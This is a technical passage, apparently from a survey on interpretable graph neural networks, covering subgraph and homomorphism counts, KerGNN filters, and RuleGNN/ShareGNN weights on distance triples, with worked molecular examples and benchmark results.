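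Whether people can interpret the weights depends on the patterns. A weight on "carbon and oxygen two bonds apart" is easy to understand. A weight on a Weisfeiler-Leman label from the fourth round is harder to interpret, because the label represents a large tree in which the same atom may appear many times, and there can be thousands of such labels. *Graph Kernel Neural Networks* (2021) attributes the decline of kernels to a general shift from hand-crafted features to models that learn their own. Poor accuracy explains the decline at most partly, since the subtree kernel outperformed every network in Bouritsas and colleagues' comparison on one set of molecules.

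### Which counts separate which graphs

Message passing cannot count cycles in general, but Chen and colleagues prove that it can count non-induced stars, whose leaves may also be connected to each other. A node with three neighbours is the centre of three such stars with two leaves each, so the network can compute the count from node degrees alone. The ring of six nodes and the pair of triangles both have six non-induced two-leaf stars. Their induced counts are 6 and 0, a difference message passing cannot detect.

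Bouritsas and colleagues derive from this a rule for which counts are worth adding to a message-passing network. Adding the non-induced count of a connected pattern lets the network distinguish more graphs unless the pattern is a star. With induced counts, the only exceptions are single nodes and single edges.

No one kind of count separates everything, however. The 1-WL test fails on all four pairs below when every node has the same label.

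| Pair of graphs | Distances | Triangles | A count that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of six; two triangles | Differ | 0; 2 | Triangles |
| Decalin; bicyclopentyl | Differ | 0; 0 | Cycles of six nodes (2; 0) |
| $K_{3,3}$; triangular prism | Same | 0; 2 | Triangles |
| Rook's graph; Shrikhande graph | Same | 32; 32 | Groups of four mutually adjacent nodes (8; 0) |

The two molecules have the same number of carbon pairs at distances 1 and 2, but at distance 3 decalin has 12 pairs and bicyclopentyl has 8. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues use the third pair of graphs, $K_{3,3}$ and the prism, to show where distances fail. $K_{3,3}$ has two groups of three nodes and every possible edge between the groups, while the prism has two triangles with matching corners joined. In both graphs, every node has three others at distance 1 and two at distance 2. A model that relies only on distances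 therefore gives both graphs the same score, whatever its weights.

The last pair is the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, each with 16 nodes. The nodes of the rook's graph are the squares of a four-by-four board, and two squares are adjacent if a rook could go from one to the other in one move. Each row and column is therefore a group of four mutually adjacent nodes, and the Shrikhande graph has no such group.

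A stronger network could instead do the counting itself. Zhou and colleagues describe one that keeps a vector for every pair of nodes. When the pair (*u*, *v*) combines information from (*u*, *w*) and (*w*, *v*), it follows a closed route through all three nodes, which plain message passing cannot recognise. The network can count cycles of up to seven nodes, and a less demanding version that keeps only pairs at most two steps apart can count cycles of up to six. But these counts are only implicit in the vectors, so the network is no easier to interpret.

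Patterns that distinguish more graphs don't guarantee better predictions. In one experiment, Bouritsas and colleagues predicted a property related to how molecules divide between water and octanol. Counts of paths and trees distinguished more atoms than counts of cycles did, and fitted the training data better. On new molecules, though, they helped little, while cycle counts helped a lot, and performance jumped once these included cycles of six atoms, the size of a benzene ring. Chemical knowledge was therefore a better guide to choosing patterns here than how many atoms the patterns could distinguish.

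### What homomorphism counts add

The other ways of counting build on a more permissive one, which counts homomorphisms. A homomorphism from a pattern to a graph assigns a graph node to every pattern node so that adjacent nodes stay adjacent, and two pattern nodes may share a graph node. A homomorphism from a chain of three atoms to cyclopropanol can put the middle atom anywhere and each end on any neighbour of it, which gives 3² + 2² + 2² + 1² = 18 homomorphisms. Eight of them put both ends on the same atom, going along a bond and back. The other ten cover each chain of three distinct atoms twice, once in each direction, so the non-induced count in the table is (18 − 8)/2 = 5.

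Curticapean, Dell and Marx (2017), in *Homomorphisms Are a Good Basis for Counting Small Subgraphs*, build on work by Lovász from the 1960s to show that this always works. The non-induced count of any pattern is a fixed weighted sum of homomorphism counts. The sum involves the pattern itself and the smaller graphs that result from merging its non-adjacent nodes. Induced counts are also weighted sums of homomorphism counts, and one can convert in the other direction too. For a cycle of five nodes, Jin, Bronstein and colleagues (2024), in *Homomorphism Counts for Graph Neural Networks*, give

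$$\mathrm{Sub}(C_5,G) = \tfrac{1}{10}\mathrm{Hom}(C_5,G) - \tfrac12 \mathrm{Hom}(T,G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Hom}(K_3,G),$$

where $K_3$ is a triangle and $T$ is a triangle with one node attached, the shape of cyclopropanol. For cyclopropanol itself, the three homomorphism counts are 40, 14 and 6. The formula gives 4 − 7 + 3 = 0, which is correct, because four atoms cannot contain a cycle of five.

This also explains why stars are the exception for message passing. A network can compute the homomorphism count of any tree by starting at the leaves and summing over neighbours at each step. Merging the leaves of a star only produces smaller stars, which are trees, but merging the two ends of a four-node chain produces a triangle.

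Jin and colleagues ask which counts a network should receive as extra inputs. They construct two graphs that each contain two five-node cycles but have different numbers of homomorphisms from such a cycle. In another pair, both graphs have 120 homomorphisms but different numbers of five-node cycles. Giving the network all the homomorphism counts in the formula for the subgraph count is at least as good as giving it either count alone, and strictly better for the five-node cycle. It also takes no more time in the worst case, since the most efficient way to count subgraphs already computes all of them.

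Despite this gain, weights on homomorphism counts are harder to interpret. Cyclopropanol has no cycle of five nodes but has 40 homomorphisms from one, so a weight of 0.1 on that count would add 4 to its score. Someone who sees the weight next to a drawing of a pentagon will almost certainly misread it. Since each kind of count is a weighted sum of the others, quite different lists of weights can also give the same predictions.

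### The cost of larger patterns

The simplest way to count a pattern with $k$ nodes in a graph with $n$ nodes is to try every choice of $k$ nodes, which takes about $n^k$ steps. For a molecule of 30 atoms, that is 27,000 steps for triangles and 729 million for patterns of six atoms. For a graph of 430 nodes, about the average in a common dataset of Reddit discussions, patterns of the same sizes take about 80 million and 6 × 10¹⁵ steps.

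Curticapean and colleagues use homomorphisms to count five-node paths in about $n^3$ steps instead of $n^5$. But they also prove that, under a standard hypothesis of complexity theory, the exponent must keep growing with pattern size for most families of patterns, including paths. Paths are hard to count because all their nodes must be different, whereas walks, which may revisit nodes, can be counted easily by repeatedly multiplying the adjacency matrix.

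Counting patterns in real molecules takes far less time than the worst case because each atom has only a few bonds, so a program can follow bonds from atom to atom instead of trying every combination. With at most four bonds per atom, there are at most 30 · 4 · 3⁴ = 9,720 ways to trace a chain of six atoms in the molecule above. Bouritsas and colleagues measured running times well below the worst case, especially for molecules and proteins, and could use cycles of up to 15 atoms on one dataset. In social networks, where many people all know each other, they looked for groups of at most five.

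The number of patterns also grows with their size. Even without node labels, there are 2 connected graphs with three nodes, 6 with four, 21 with five, 112 with six and 853 with seven. Each needs its own weight, and the larger ones tend to occur in too few training graphs for their weights to be estimated reliably. A common compromise is to use patterns of three to six nodes, which gives 141 patterns, including triangles and benzene rings. Models that need only one family of patterns, such as cycles, can use larger ones.

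Distance triples avoid most of this computation. Seiffarth estimates that finding all pairwise distances takes about $n(n+m)$ steps for a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, which is under 2,000 for a molecule with 30 atoms and 32 bonds. Finding the distance between two atoms ten bonds apart takes no more work than for two atoms two bonds apart.

### Counts as extra inputs

Having counted the patterns, one can simply hand the numbers to a message-passing network. Bouritsas and colleagues do this in their Graph Substructure Network. A program counts the chosen patterns before training and records how often each node, or each edge, plays each role in them. A node $v$ then receives messages of the form

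$$m_v = \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \mathrm{MLP}(h_v, h_u, x_v, x_u),$$

where $x_v$ and $x_u$ are the lists of counts and the rest works as before. The version with edge counts is at least as powerful. In a test on highly regular graphs of up to 35 nodes, counts of cycles or paths with up to six nodes let it tell every pair apart. Networks equivalent to the 1-WL test failed on every pair.

*Homomorphism Counts as Structural Encodings for Graph Learning* (2024) similarly uses homomorphism counts as input features. As with the triangle feature in the six-node example, the first layer mixes the counts with the other features, so no learned weight belongs to a particular pattern. Bouritsas and colleagues show that cycles improve predictions on the task, but finding out whether a particular ring raised or lowered a particular molecule's score would still require a post-hoc explainer.

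### Filters that look like patterns

Another approach is to let the network learn the small graphs itself. Feng, You and colleagues (2022), in *KerGNNs*, replace the sum over neighbours with a comparison between graphs. Their network, KerGNN, has a set of trainable small graphs called filters, and each filter has adjustable edge strengths and node features. A layer works as follows:

1. For each node $v$, take the subgraph $G_v$ formed by the node, its neighbours and all the edges among them.
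2. Compare $G_v$ with each filter $H_i$ using a random walk kernel.
3. Use the result for $H_i$ as the $i$-th number in the node's new vector.

Further layers repeat this, and a perceptron classifies the graph from the summed vectors. Feng and colleagues present the model as more interpretable than ordinary message passing because one can draw its filters after training.

What a drawn filter means depends on the kernel, which counts walks that two graphs have in common and not occurrences of one graph in the other. If all nodes have the same feature, the term for walks of $p$ steps is just a product,

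$$K_p(G_v,H) = W_p(G_v)\,W_p(H),$$

where $W_p$ is the number of $p$-step walks in a graph. A ring of six nodes has $6 \cdot 2^p$ such walks, because each walk can start at six nodes and go either way at every step. Two separate triangles also have $6 \cdot 2^p$, and one triangle has $3 \cdot 2^p$. A filter that looks like a hexagon therefore gives exactly the same results as a filter that looks like two triangles, and always twice the result of a single triangle. The next layer can easily absorb that factor of two, so the size of a ring in such a drawing means nothing.

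A filter can also detect a structure it doesn't contain. In the ring of six nodes, each node and its neighbours form a chain with 4 one-step walks, whereas in the two triangles they form a triangle with 6. A filter that consists of a single edge has 2 one-step walks, so the products are 8 and 12. KerGNN can thus separate the two graphs, which the 1-WL test cannot, without a triangle in any of its filters. Trained filters have unequal edge strengths and node features, so exact ties of this kind will be rare, but the basic kernel still compares walks. (One variant adds a trainable weight for each pair of nodes.)

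Feng and colleagues trained KerGNN on MUTAG, removed the weak edges from the filters and drew what remained. Most filters contained rings, and some contained two joined rings. The rings need not have six nodes, they note, because they had limited filters to eight nodes. Feng and colleagues conclude that carbon rings are important for mutagenicity. The drawings are weak evidence for this because, as they also point out, most molecules in MUTAG contain rings of six carbons, so filters with rings may only show what is common in the data. A filter also does not indicate which class it favours, because the perceptron determines that later.

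Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, tested such filters more systematically. They randomly altered the nodes or edges of the filters in trained networks and recomputed the explanations of individual predictions. The highlighted nodes changed little. The results of different filters were also correlated across graphs, so many filters were redundant, as one would expect if quite different shapes can have similar numbers of walks. The first finding is not conclusive, because the explanations keep only nodes above a threshold, which can hide small changes. Still, if changing a filter barely affects the explanation, a drawing of that filter is a poor guide to the prediction.

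Proszewska and Siddharth also compared the highlighted nodes with the annotated motif on an artificial dataset. KerGNN classified 99.4% of the graphs correctly, but the overlap was only 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.51 for GIN with an ordinary post-hoc explainer. This overlap measures plausibility, and the results varied a good deal between runs. They then built a revised model, XGKN, which counts only walks starting at the central node and replaces the final perceptron with a single linear layer. Its overlap was 0.50. XGKN has one weight per filter and class, but the weight multiplies a measure of how unevenly the filter's results are spread over the nodes, so it is not the amount that one more occurrence of a pattern adds to the class score.

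### Counts that carry the weights

A model can be explained in terms of counts only if its learned weights apply directly to the counts. The support vector machine on distance triples meets this condition, and two recent networks use the same idea more flexibly. Seiffarth's ShareGNN gives each distance triple a number that scales the signal between two nodes. AMIGA, by Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues, learns a curve that turns a node's participation count for each motif into a contribution.

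## Weights assigned by structural rules: RuleGNN and ShareGNN

The learned weights in a message-passing network act on node features, while the edges only determine which nodes' features are added together. RuleGNN, presented in *Rule Based Learning with Dynamic (Graph) Neural Networks* (Seiffarth, 2024), puts the learned weights on pairs of nodes instead. It keeps all its weights in a pool and assembles a new matrix from them for each graph.

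### A new matrix for every graph

RuleGNN starts with one number per node. For a graph $G$ with $n$ nodes, these numbers form a vector $x$, and one layer computes

$$x' = \sigma(W_G\,x + b_G),$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. In the experiments it is tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The matrix $W_G$ has a row and a column for every node, and its cell $(i,j)$ scales the signal that node $i$ receives from node $j$. A program fills the cells as follows:

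1. Give every node $i$ a label $l(i)$, such as its chemical element.
2. For every ordered pair of nodes, form the triple $(l(i),\, l(j),\, p(i,j))$. The last entry is a property of the pair, which in the experiments is the distance between the two nodes.
3. If the distance is not in a chosen set $\mathcal{D}$, put a zero in the cell.
4. Otherwise, put the weight that belongs to the triple in the cell.

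Steps 2 to 4 amount to a rule function $R$, which maps each pair of nodes either to 0 or to the index of a weight in the pool:

$$W_G(i,j) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } R(i,j)=0,\\ w_{R(i,j)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Two pairs with an allowed distance get the same weight exactly when their triples agree, even if they are in different graphs. Training adjusts the weights in the pool but not the rule function, which someone has to choose beforehand. The vector $b_G$ works in the same way, with one learned number per node label. The scheme also covers fully connected layers, whose rule gives every cell its own weight, and the convolutional layers common in image recognition, whose rule reuses one small square of weights across the image.

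RuleGNN mostly uses node labels that are more detailed than the chemical element. One option is the node's Weisfeiler-Leman label after a few rounds. The program keeps the $L-1$ most frequent labels and merges the rest into one. The other option is to count how often the node participates in each of a list of patterns, such as all cycles of up to ten nodes. Two nodes share a label only if all their counts agree. The program treats both kinds of labels only as names, so what the network learns about nodes in two rings does not carry over to nodes in three rings.

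With $L$ labels and $|\mathcal{D}|$ allowed distances, a layer can have at most $L \cdot L \cdot |\mathcal{D}|$ weights in its matrix. For NCI1, a dataset of 4,110 molecules, the best RuleGNN used 500 labels and distances from 1 to 10, which allows up to 2.5 million weights.

An aggregation layer then turns the $n$ node values into one score per class. Each node label has a learned weight $\omega$ for each class, and the score is

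$$s(G) = \beta + \sum_i \omega_{l(i)}\, x'_i,$$

followed by another nonlinear function. The weights in $W_G$ are the encoder weights and the $\omega$ are the decoder weights. The two parts may use different labels. Most of the published RuleGNNs have only one encoder layer, so there are just two steps between the input and the score.

### Ethylene by hand

Ethylene has two carbons joined to each other, and each carbon has two hydrogens. This time we keep the hydrogens, use elements as labels and allow distances 1 and 2. All inputs are 1 and there are no constants. Suppose training produced these encoder weights, with the receiving atom named first:

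$$w_{(C,C,1)}=0.5,\quad w_{(C,H,1)}=0.2,\quad w_{(C,H,2)}=-0.1,$$
$$w_{(H,C,1)}=0.3,\quad w_{(H,C,2)}=0,\quad w_{(H,H,2)}=-0.4.$$

If we list the four hydrogens first and the two carbons last, the rule function produces the matrix

$$W_G=\begin{pmatrix}
0&-0.4&0&0&0.3&0\\
-0.4&0&0&0&0.3&0\\
0&0&0&-0.4&0&0.3\\
0&0&-0.4&0&0&0.3\\
0.2&0.2&-0.1&-0.1&0&0.5\\
-0.1&-0.1&0.2&0.2&0.5&0
\end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros have different causes. Hydrogens at opposite ends of the molecule are three bonds apart, a distance the rule excludes. The rule allows the two-bond distance between a hydrogen and the far carbon, but the weight for that triple happens to be zero.

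Since all inputs are 1, each atom's new value is the sum of its row. A carbon gets 0.5 + 2 · 0.2 − 2 · 0.1 = 0.7, and a hydrogen gets 0.3 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.1. With decoder weights of 1 for carbon and −0.5 for hydrogen, the total is 2 · 0.7 + 4 · 0.05 = 1.6. ShareGNN, the later version of the network, divides this total by the number of nodes, which gives 0.267.

We can get the same figure without the matrix by counting triples:

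| Triple (receiver first) | Count | Encoder weight | Decoder weight of receiver | Product of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C, 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C, H, 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C, H, 2 | 4 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| H, C, 1 | 4 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| H, C, 2 | 4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| H, H, 2 | 4 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.8 |

The last column adds up to 1.6. In general, without the nonlinear function,

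$$s(G)=\frac1n\sum_{(a,b,d)} \omega_a\, w_{(a,b,d)}\; c_{(a,b,d)}(G),$$

where $c_{(a,b,d)}(G)$ is the number of ordered pairs with that triple. This is the weighted sum of pattern counts from the start, with distance triples as the patterns and a division by the size of the molecule. The coefficient of a triple is the product of an encoder weight and a decoder weight, so the −0.4 between hydrogens actually raises the score, and the sign of an encoder weight means nothing on its own. If the decoder uses different labels from the encoder, each triple splits further according to the receiver's decoder label.

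The tanh function makes this reading approximate. It turns 0.7 into 0.604 and −0.1 into about −0.0997, and the node average falls from 0.267 to about 0.235. The decoder then applies its own tanh to the result. The contributions no longer add up, because the effect of each one depends on what else reaches the same atom. The carbon–carbon term alone would give a carbon a value of 0.46, but it adds only 0.41 when the hydrogens already contribute 0.2. For small values tanh is nearly a straight line, so the sum of counts is a good approximation.

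The same pool works for a molecule of any size. Cyclopropenylidene is a ring of three carbons, two of which carry a hydrogen. Its matrix has five rows instead of six, and it contains no hydrogen–hydrogen weight because the hydrogens are three bonds apart. Without tanh, the matrix gives an average of 0.54.

### An expressivity theorem about the labels

Seiffarth proves that for any two non-isomorphic graphs there is a RuleGNN that gives them different outputs. The proof uses a labelling in which some label $a$ occurs a different number of times in the two graphs. The RuleGNN has no encoder, every input is 1, and the decoder weight is 1 for label $a$ and 0 for every other label. The decoder's sum is then the number of nodes with label $a$, which differs between the graphs. Such a labelling always exists, because stronger versions of the Weisfeiler-Leman procedure, which colour groups of nodes,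 can separate any two non-isomorphic graphs if the groups are large enough.

This proof relies entirely on the labelling. It would also hold for a weighted sum of label counts without a network, and the labels it needs can take a great deal of computation. The theorem guarantees that the network can distinguish any graphs that its labels distinguish. With labels that are easy to compute, the usual limits remain. For example, if all nodes have the same label, $K_{3,3}$ and the triangular prism still get the same score.

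Seiffarth repeats the proof for ShareGNN but assumes that the graphs have the same number of nodes. ShareGNN needs this assumption because its decoder takes an average. Two separate copies of a graph contain every label twice as often as one copy, but also have twice as many nodes, so the averages are the same. The encoder does not help, because no path connects the copies and so there is no distance between them. Unless the labels reflect the size of the whole graph, no choice of weights can distinguish one copy from two. RuleGNN does not have this problem because it takes a plain sum.

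Even with simple labels, distances separate some graphs that message passing cannot tell apart, such as decalin and bicyclopentyl. This advantage is not unique to RuleGNN. *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024) notes that a graph transformer with access to shortest-path distances can also separate a pair of graphs that the 1-WL test cannot.

*1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (2022) reports that a single round of the ordinary 1-WL test identifies more than 94% of the graphs in 10 of 11 common datasets, and all non-isomorphic graphs in 8 of them. The exception is MUTAG, at 32%. So on most of these datasets, separating graphs that the 1-WL test confuses can't account for much of a new network's accuracy.

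### What ShareGNN changes

ShareGNN, which Seiffarth published in May 2026, keeps the triples and the pool. Each node can now carry a vector of several features instead of a single number:

$$X' = \sigma(\Theta_G X + B_G).$$

Here $X$ has one row per node, $\Theta_G$ is the matrix assembled from the pool, and $B_G$ holds the constants for each label. The weight for a triple is still a single number that scales the sender's whole vector, so this step moves information between nodes without mixing features.

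A layer can also have several heads, which are parallel copies with their own pools and possibly their own labels. One head might label atoms by element and another by the rings that contain them. Another learned layer then combines the heads' outputs. The designer can restrict the set of valid triples directly, for example by excluding those rare in the data.

In the main classification experiments, Seiffarth used very little of this flexibility. The model had one encoder layer with one head, and for molecules it had weights for distances up to 6. The input was a 1 for every node, so chemical elements entered only through the labels. For molecules, Seiffarth tried ten kinds of label for the encoder and the same ten for the decoder, and chose among the 100 combinations using validation data. With a single layer, increasing the maximum distance from 1 to 12 improved accuracy on NCI1 from 82.9%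 to 85.6%. Stacking layers helped less, and with more than four the model could no longer fit the data.

The main computational demand is memory. The program has to record which weight applies to each pair of nodes, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. A molecule with 30 atoms has 900 ordered pairs, counting each atom with itself, and a social network with 100,000 members has ten billion. Excluding distant pairs reduces the number, but less so in dense graphs, where almost all nodes are close to each other. Standard software is also poorly suited to matrices that change with every input, and Seiffarth's program ran about three times faster on an ordinary processor than on a graphics card.

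### How many weights there are to read

Seiffarth presents the clear structural meaning of each weight as a main advantage of the design. That is true of any single weight, but the best models have a great many of them:

| Dataset | Graphs | Encoder labels | Encoder weights | Decoder weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI109 (molecules) | 4,127 | Weisfeiler-Leman, 3 rounds | 925,878 | 78 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 4,110 | Weisfeiler-Leman, 2 rounds | 381,145 | 8,118 |
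| DHFR (molecules) | 756 | Weisfeiler-Leman, 2 rounds | 53,715 | 292 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 4,337 | Weisfeiler-Leman, 1 round | 28,638 | 30 |
| IMDB-BINARY (social networks) | 1,000 | Triangles, squares and degree | 19,332 | 64 |
| IMDB-MULTI (social networks) | 1,500 | Triangles, squares and degree | 10,003 | 180 |

NCI109 has about 224 encoder weights per molecule. Most of them come from the labels. NCI1 has 37 kinds of atom, so using elements as labels and distances up to 6 would give at most 8,251 encoder weights. Even that is a lot to inspect. With two rounds of Weisfeiler-Leman labels, each weight applies to a pair such as "a carbon with this neighbourhood, four bonds from a nitrogen with that neighbourhood".

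More than half of the triples in NCI1 and NCI109 occur only once in the dataset. If that one occurrence is in a training molecule, the weight can reflect little besides that molecule's class and the model's error on it. If it is in a test molecule, training never changes the weight, which keeps its starting value of 0.001. A value near zero can therefore mean either that a relation has no effect or that it never appeared in training.

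Seiffarth pruned the model by removing all triples that occurred fewer than a given number of times and training on the rest. Accuracy stayed fairly stable up to a threshold of nine occurrences on NCI1 and about 20 on IMDB-BINARY, which eliminated more than 80% of the weights in both cases. On DHFR and IMDB-MULTI, removing about 80% of the weights lowered accuracy only slightly, while accuracy on NCI109 fell faster. Keeping only the rare triples worked worse than keeping only the frequent ones, even when it left more weights. The model can thus mostly do without the weights for rare triples, and removing them makes it easier to defend as a description of general relations.

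Pruning the NCI1 model by 80% still leaves around 76,000 weights, which is far too many to audit. But a molecule with 30 atoms involves at most 900, and these can be sorted by size. Seiffarth also expects weights learned on one dataset to be useful on another, because a triple has the same definition in every dataset, but leaves testing this to future work.

### Rings, skip links and snowflakes

Real datasets rarely come with a known correct rule, so Seiffarth also tests the networks on artificial graphs.

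- **LongRings** has 1,200 rings of 100 nodes. Four nodes, spaced 25 steps apart, have the labels 1 to 4, and all others have the label 0. The class depends on which label is directly opposite label 1.
- **EvenOddRingsCount** has 1,200 rings of 16 nodes, labelled 0 to 15 in varying order. For each pair of opposite nodes, one adds the two labels. The class is 0 if more of the eight sums are even than odd, and 1 otherwise.
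- **EvenOddRings** uses the same rings. Let $x$ be the label opposite node 0, and $y$ and $z$ the labels four steps from node 0 on either side. The four classes are the combinations of $x$ being even or odd and $y+z$ being even or odd.
- **Circular skip links** is an older test with 150 graphs of 41 nodes in ten classes. Each graph is a ring with extra edges that skip a fixed number of nodes, and the class is the length of the skip.
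- **Snowflakes** has 1,000 graphs. Each is a ring of 3 to 12 nodes with one of four motifs hanging from every ring node. One ring node is marked, and the class is the motif attached to it.

| Task | Guessing | GIN | Weisfeiler-Leman kernel | RuleGNN | ShareGNN | Distances that RuleGNN may use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongRings | 33% | 32.0% | 100% | 99.0% | 100% | 25 |
| EvenOddRingsCount | 50% | 51.0% | 47.8% | 100% | 100% | 8 |
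| EvenOddRings | 25% | 26.8% | 26.8% | 90.2% | 99.9% | 8, then 4 |
| Circular skip links | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Snowflakes | 25% | 24.5% | 27.9% | 97.9% | 98.0% | 3 |

The last column matters as much as the accuracies because, in the ring tasks, the designer knew which distances determined the class and gave the network weights for those distances only. Seiffarth acknowledges this and calls it expert knowledge. ShareGNN received similar help, with distances 0 and 50 for LongRings. The results show that the network can learn the right weights when it has almost no others to learn, but not that training would pick out the right distance from the fifty that occur in a ring of 100 nodes.

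GIN received no such help in these tests. If its input graphs had an extra edge between opposite nodes, the node labelled 1 would receive the label of the node opposite in a single layer. The Weisfeiler-Leman kernel's perfect score shows that the 1-WL test can solve LongRings. A node about halfway between two labelled nodes is 12 steps from one and 13 from the other, so after 13 rounds its colour reflects both, and the colours reveal which labels are next to each other on the ring. A message-passing network with 12 layers or fewer must fail because even that node does not receive both labels. The task therefore measures how far information travels in a few layers, and RuleGNN has an advantage because it can cover any distance in one step.

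EvenOddRingsCount illustrates what the weights store. Its 16 labels form 16 · 15 = 240 ordered pairs, and the encoder has exactly 240 weights. A plain pattern sum solves the task if every pair with an even sum has a positive weight, every other pair has a negative weight of the same size, and a small constant breaks ties. The two labels in each unordered pair appear opposite each other about 80 times in the dataset, which is enough to learn every weight. A reader could notice the parity rule in the table of weights, but the network stores it as 240 separate numbers and would have no weight for a node with a new label, such as 16.

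EvenOddRings needs two layers because $y$ and $z$ are opposite each other. The first layer combines opposite nodes, and the second passes the results to nodes four steps away. Seiffarth drew the trained weights and found that the largest ones in the second layer connect node 0 with the relevant nodes, those four steps away. Because the true rule is known here, this is better evidence than a similar drawing of a real molecule, though the designer had already excluded every other distance.

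For circular skip links, the labels come from counts of cycles with up to ten nodes. Rotating the ring can map any node to any other, so all 41 nodes of a graph are in the same number of cycles of each length and should get the same label. Graphs with different skip lengths get different labels. The labels therefore distinguish the classes before training begins, and the network only has to learn which label goes with which class.

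Snowflakes is harder to solve by labelling alone. Naik, Polster and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Graph Neural Network Enhancement via Frequent Subgraph Mining of Explanations*, designed the four motifs so that the 1-WL test detects only a node's distance from the ring. Two of the motifs are the same graph, attached to the ring at different nodes. (Seiffarth describes all four as non-isomorphic, which is correct only if the point of attachment counts.) Counting cycles in a whole motif therefore can't separate these two, and the position of the cycles relative to the ring matters. ShareGNN's encoder labels combine a node's cycle counts with whether it is the marked node, so a weight can belong to a pair such as the marked node and a node with particular cycle counts three steps away. *RuleGNNs*, a shorter version of Seiffarth's 2024 paper, reports that each of the four motifs is recognisable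 in a drawing of the learned weights.

Here too, the designer selected the patterns and the distance. Naik and colleagues used the same motifs to show that a program can find useful patterns itself. Their task was to identify the motif and the distance from the ring for each of 180 nodes in one graph. The method repeats these steps:

1. Train an ordinary message-passing network to classify the nodes.
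2. Run GNNExplainer on every node to get an explanatory subgraph.
3. For each class, find the largest patterns that recur in many of these subgraphs, and keep those that best predict the class.
4. Give each node a new input feature for each pattern, 1 if the pattern fits at that node and 0 if not, and start again.

The initial network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases and false alarms, was 10%. It rose to 57%, 98% and 100% after one, two and three rounds. The first patterns were only stars, which show just that a node has at least a certain number of neighbours. Even these improved the network enough to produce more informative explanations in the next round. The patterns are still inputs to a message-passing network, so none of them has its own weight. But the method might supply the patterns for a model such as ShareGNN, whose labels users currently choose from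 their own knowledge or by trying many options.

### Counting with the counts supplied

Seiffarth also uses a benchmark in which the network must predict how often a small pattern occurs in a graph. Chen and colleagues proved that message passing cannot do this in many cases. The benchmark has 5,000 artificial graphs with 10 to 30 nodes, including 1,500 for training and 2,500 for testing. The figures below are average errors in thousandths, so lower is better. In the row "one pattern", a separate ShareGNN learns each count, and in the row "all patterns", a single network learns all six counts. The other two rows show networks designed to be more expressive than the 1-WL test.

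| Network | Triangle | Triangle with a tail | Star | 4-cycle | 5-cycle | 6-cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN | 8.9 | 9.6 | 14.8 | 9.0 | 13.7 | 16.7 |
| GNN-SSWL+ | 6.4 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 10.8 | 15.4 |
| ShareGNN, one pattern | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| ShareGNN, all patterns | 3.3 | 9.1 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

ShareGNN has the lowest errors, but for four of the six patterns it only has to add up counts it is given, while the other models have to detect the cycles themselves. Four of its five heads label nodes by the number of 3-, 4-, 5- and 6-cycles that contain them, which a separate program counts before training. To find the number of triangles, the network only has to learn that a node in one triangle contributes a third to the total, a node in two triangles two thirds, and so on. The fifth head labels nodes by their degree, which is enough to calculate the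 number of non-induced stars.

The triangle with a tail is the exception. Its count depends on both triangles and degrees, because every additional neighbour of a triangle's corner makes another tail. No single head has both pieces of information, so the network must combine two heads. The separate network does this well, but the joint one has an error of 9.1, against 6.7 for GNN-SSWL+.

The joint network is also harder to interpret. When each network learned a single count, the head for the relevant cycle was the most active in Seiffarth's drawings. No head stood out in the network that learned all six counts. Labelling the heads by pattern is thus not enough to show which pattern a prediction relies on, even when the correct answer is the number of patterns.

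### A learned adjacency matrix

The 2024 paper contrasts RuleGNN with "the standard message passing model". The 2026 paper describes ShareGNN as message passing with a learnable adjacency matrix, and compares its layer with that of a graph convolutional network:

$$\text{GCN:}\;\; \sigma(\tilde A\, X\, W) \qquad\qquad \text{ShareGNN:}\;\; \sigma(\Theta_G\, X\, W).$$

In both models, the matrix on the left moves information between nodes and $W$ mixes the features. In the GCN, $\tilde A$ is computed directly from the edges and training adjusts only $W$. In ShareGNN, training also adjusts the entries of $\Theta_G$, which can link nodes at any allowed distance.

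The later description is the better one. Veličković (2022), in *Message passing all the way up*, argues that practically any useful function of a graph can be written as message passing between pairs of nodes if the graph can be modified first, and that most methods advertised as going "beyond message passing" do just that. He suggests calling them "augmented message passing". ShareGNN fits this account well, because one could join every two nodes at an allowed distance by an edge, label the edge with its triple, and run a network that learns one number per type of edge. Relational graph convolutional networks also learn weights for each type of edge, but they take the types from the data, whereas ShareGNN derives them from the structure of the graph. Graph transformers also let distant nodes exchange information, but they calculate the strength of each connection from the features of the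 two nodes, so they have no fixed table of weights to consult.

How readable ShareGNN is therefore depends on how much computation lies between a weight and the score, and has little to do with whether the model counts as message passing. With one encoder layer and one number per node, each weight multiplies the count of its triple, apart from the effect of tanh. With a second layer, this no longer holds, even without tanh. In the ethylene example, a hydrogen could affect a carbon, which then affects the other carbon, and the score would contain the product of both weights. The six encoder weights can form 18 such chains of two, and each weight appears in several of them, so no triple has its own coefficient.

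Seiffarth's model for ZINC, a dataset for predicting a numerical property of molecules, has a single encoder layer whose many heads label atoms by rings, elements, degrees and neighbourhoods. A learned layer combines the heads' outputs into 100 features per node. The decoder then pools the nodes, using ten heads for each kind of label, and a perceptron computes the prediction. Each encoder weight still belongs to a named relation, but measuring how much that relation contributed to a prediction would require a post-hoc explainer, as it would for GIN.

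## Additive models over features, distances and patterns

In a weighted sum of pattern counts, every further occurrence of a pattern changes the score by the same amount. Generalized additive models, which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1986, replace each weight with a curve, called a shape function, and add up the results:

$$s(x) = \beta + \sum_k f_k(x_k).$$

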